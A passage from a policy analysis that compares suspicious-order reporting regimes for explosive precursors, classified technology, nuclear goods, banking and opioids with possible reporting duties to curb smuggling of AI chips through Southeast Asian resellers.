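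The Commission also found that many sellers knew too little about the rules. A stricter regulation, European Union (2019), added a duty to verify buyers and applies to online marketplaces as well as shops. Both must report their suspicions within 24 hours, even if they refuse the sale. Each country has at least one contact point for the reports. Germany has 16, one for each state's police, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). If a buyer tried shops in three German states, the reports could go to three offices, which might not notice the pattern unless they compared records. The Commission was still evaluating the stricter rules in November 2025.

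Hübelbauer (2026), in *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status*, argues that a would-be bomber can get around the rules by posing as a professional user. Members of the public need a licence to buy the restricted chemicals, where their country allows it at all, but professional users don't. The shop must decide whether to believe the buyer, much as a server maker must decide whether a new company really runs a data centre.

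Manufactured explosives have much tighter controls. Before each transfer, an authority in the buyer's country checks that the buyer is allowed to have them, and its approval document, which lists the quantity, route and dates, travels with the goods. Since November 2026, BIS has also had to approve most sales of controlled chips to Malaysia in advance. But the official who checks an explosives buyer works in the buyer's country and can visit the site or ask the local police, while BIS is in Washington and has to rely on papers, its few officers abroad or the Malaysian government.

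### Two systems with little public evidence

Defence contractors with access to classified material must report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, even if they haven't lost or sold anything. These can include unexpected requests for technical details, offers to buy restricted parts and approaches to employees at conferences. In return, the agency briefs contractors and publishes figures on where the approaches come from, the technologies sought and the methods used. Those figures show what foreign buyers want but don't measure how much technology the reports protected.

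Defence contractors have a strong reason to report, because a firm that loses its clearance loses its classified contracts. That threat depends on inspections, however, and the US Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that the Defense Security Service, which then oversaw cleared contractors, had been unable to review about 60% of cleared facilities in fiscal 2016.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects similar information from firms that make goods with nuclear uses. It began after investigators exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. With their governments' agreement, firms voluntarily pass on suspicious-looking inquiries, including those they turned down. An inquiry from an unknown trading company may mean little to the firm, but IAEA analysts can compare it with inquiries to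 firms in other countries and with what inspectors have seen. The agency keeps this information confidential, and no public figures show whether the inquiries have led it to any secret programme.

### How AI chips compare

| Feature | Other systems | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reporters | About 335,000 filers in US banking, 1,400 opioid firms | A few designers and large server makers, but many small resellers and cloud providers |
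| Size of a transaction | As little as $5,000 for a bank report | About $18 million for 64 servers, even at H100 prices |
| Buying pattern | Pharmacies reorder constantly, so a change stands out | A front company may place one large order |
| Registration of buyers | Everyone in the opioid trade must register | None |
| View after the sale | The next bank may see the money | The seller may never hear from the buyer again |
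| Chance of recovery | Banks can freeze money if they act quickly | Officials can stop a shipment, but rarely get chips back from China |
| Seller's stake | Usually small for one bank account or pharmacy | Billions of dollars for the largest customers |
| Refused or attempted deals | Often reportable | No general duty to report |

Chip orders are far fewer and larger than bank transactions, so reports about them would be much easier to review. If smugglers had bought all of the roughly 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate in orders of 512, like the invented order, they would have placed about 910 orders in two years. Even with many false alarms, a chip system would produce a tiny fraction of the reports that banks file. The roughly 1,125 flagged orders in the earlier invented example would come to four or five each working day, few enough for officials to read every one and record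 what it led to.

Individual reports would also matter more for chips than for medicines. A representative of pharmacists told GAO that stopping one order would rarely have a significant effect on public health, and most of the drug firms and associations it asked saw little value in sharing reports in real time. One chip order can be worth more than many smugglers' entire business, so a report that arrives a day before shipment could be much more useful than a trend that emerges a year later. The DEA's triggers would not transfer well either, because an order of unusual size is easy to spot when a pharmacy has been buying for ten years, but a six-month-old data centre company has no history to compare it with.

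Unlike the rules for chips, most of the other systems also cover deals that are never completed. Banks must report attempted transactions, European sellers must report suspicious buyers they turn away, and defence contractors must report unsuccessful approaches. The IAEA's voluntary programme also focuses on inquiries.

Foreign resellers would put a chip reporting system at a serious disadvantage compared with the opioid one. The DEA can inspect any pharmacy or distributor in its closed system and revoke its registration. A reseller in Johor doesn't need to register with BIS to buy Nvidia servers from another reseller, and American officials may not know that it exists. A reporting duty that covered only designers and large server makers would be cheap to run, but their reports would mostly describe the first buyer. Extending the duty to every reseller would cover more of the supply chain,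 but it would require help from governments whose own laws may not prohibit the resales. The opioid system failed even with registration and domestic police, so a chip system without them would need better follow-up on reports just to do as well.

When a server is resold after delivery and leaves a Malaysian data centre on a truck, nobody has a duty to watch for suspicious activity unless a forwarder recognises it. In American banking, when a suspect moves money to a second bank, that bank has to watch for suspicious activity too. The EU requires sellers and professional users of chemicals that can be made into explosives to report significant thefts and disappearances. Export licences could require chip buyers to do the same. Smugglers wouldn't report their own diversion, but failing to report would be a separate violation if an inspector later found servers missing.

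Suppliers' commercial interest in keeping their customers is harder to address. A bank can usually close one account without much loss, although TD Bank's penalty shows that banks also fail to report. No supplier would lightly report a customer the size of Megaspeed. McKesson's 16 reports suggest that officials should look for firms that report too little as well as buyers who order too much. If three server makers had similar customers in Southeast Asia and one never reported any of them, BIS could audit that firm first. Such comparisons would need a common form and agreed reasons for suspicion, which the DEA lacked. Otherwise, a firm might report less only because it defines suspicion differently.
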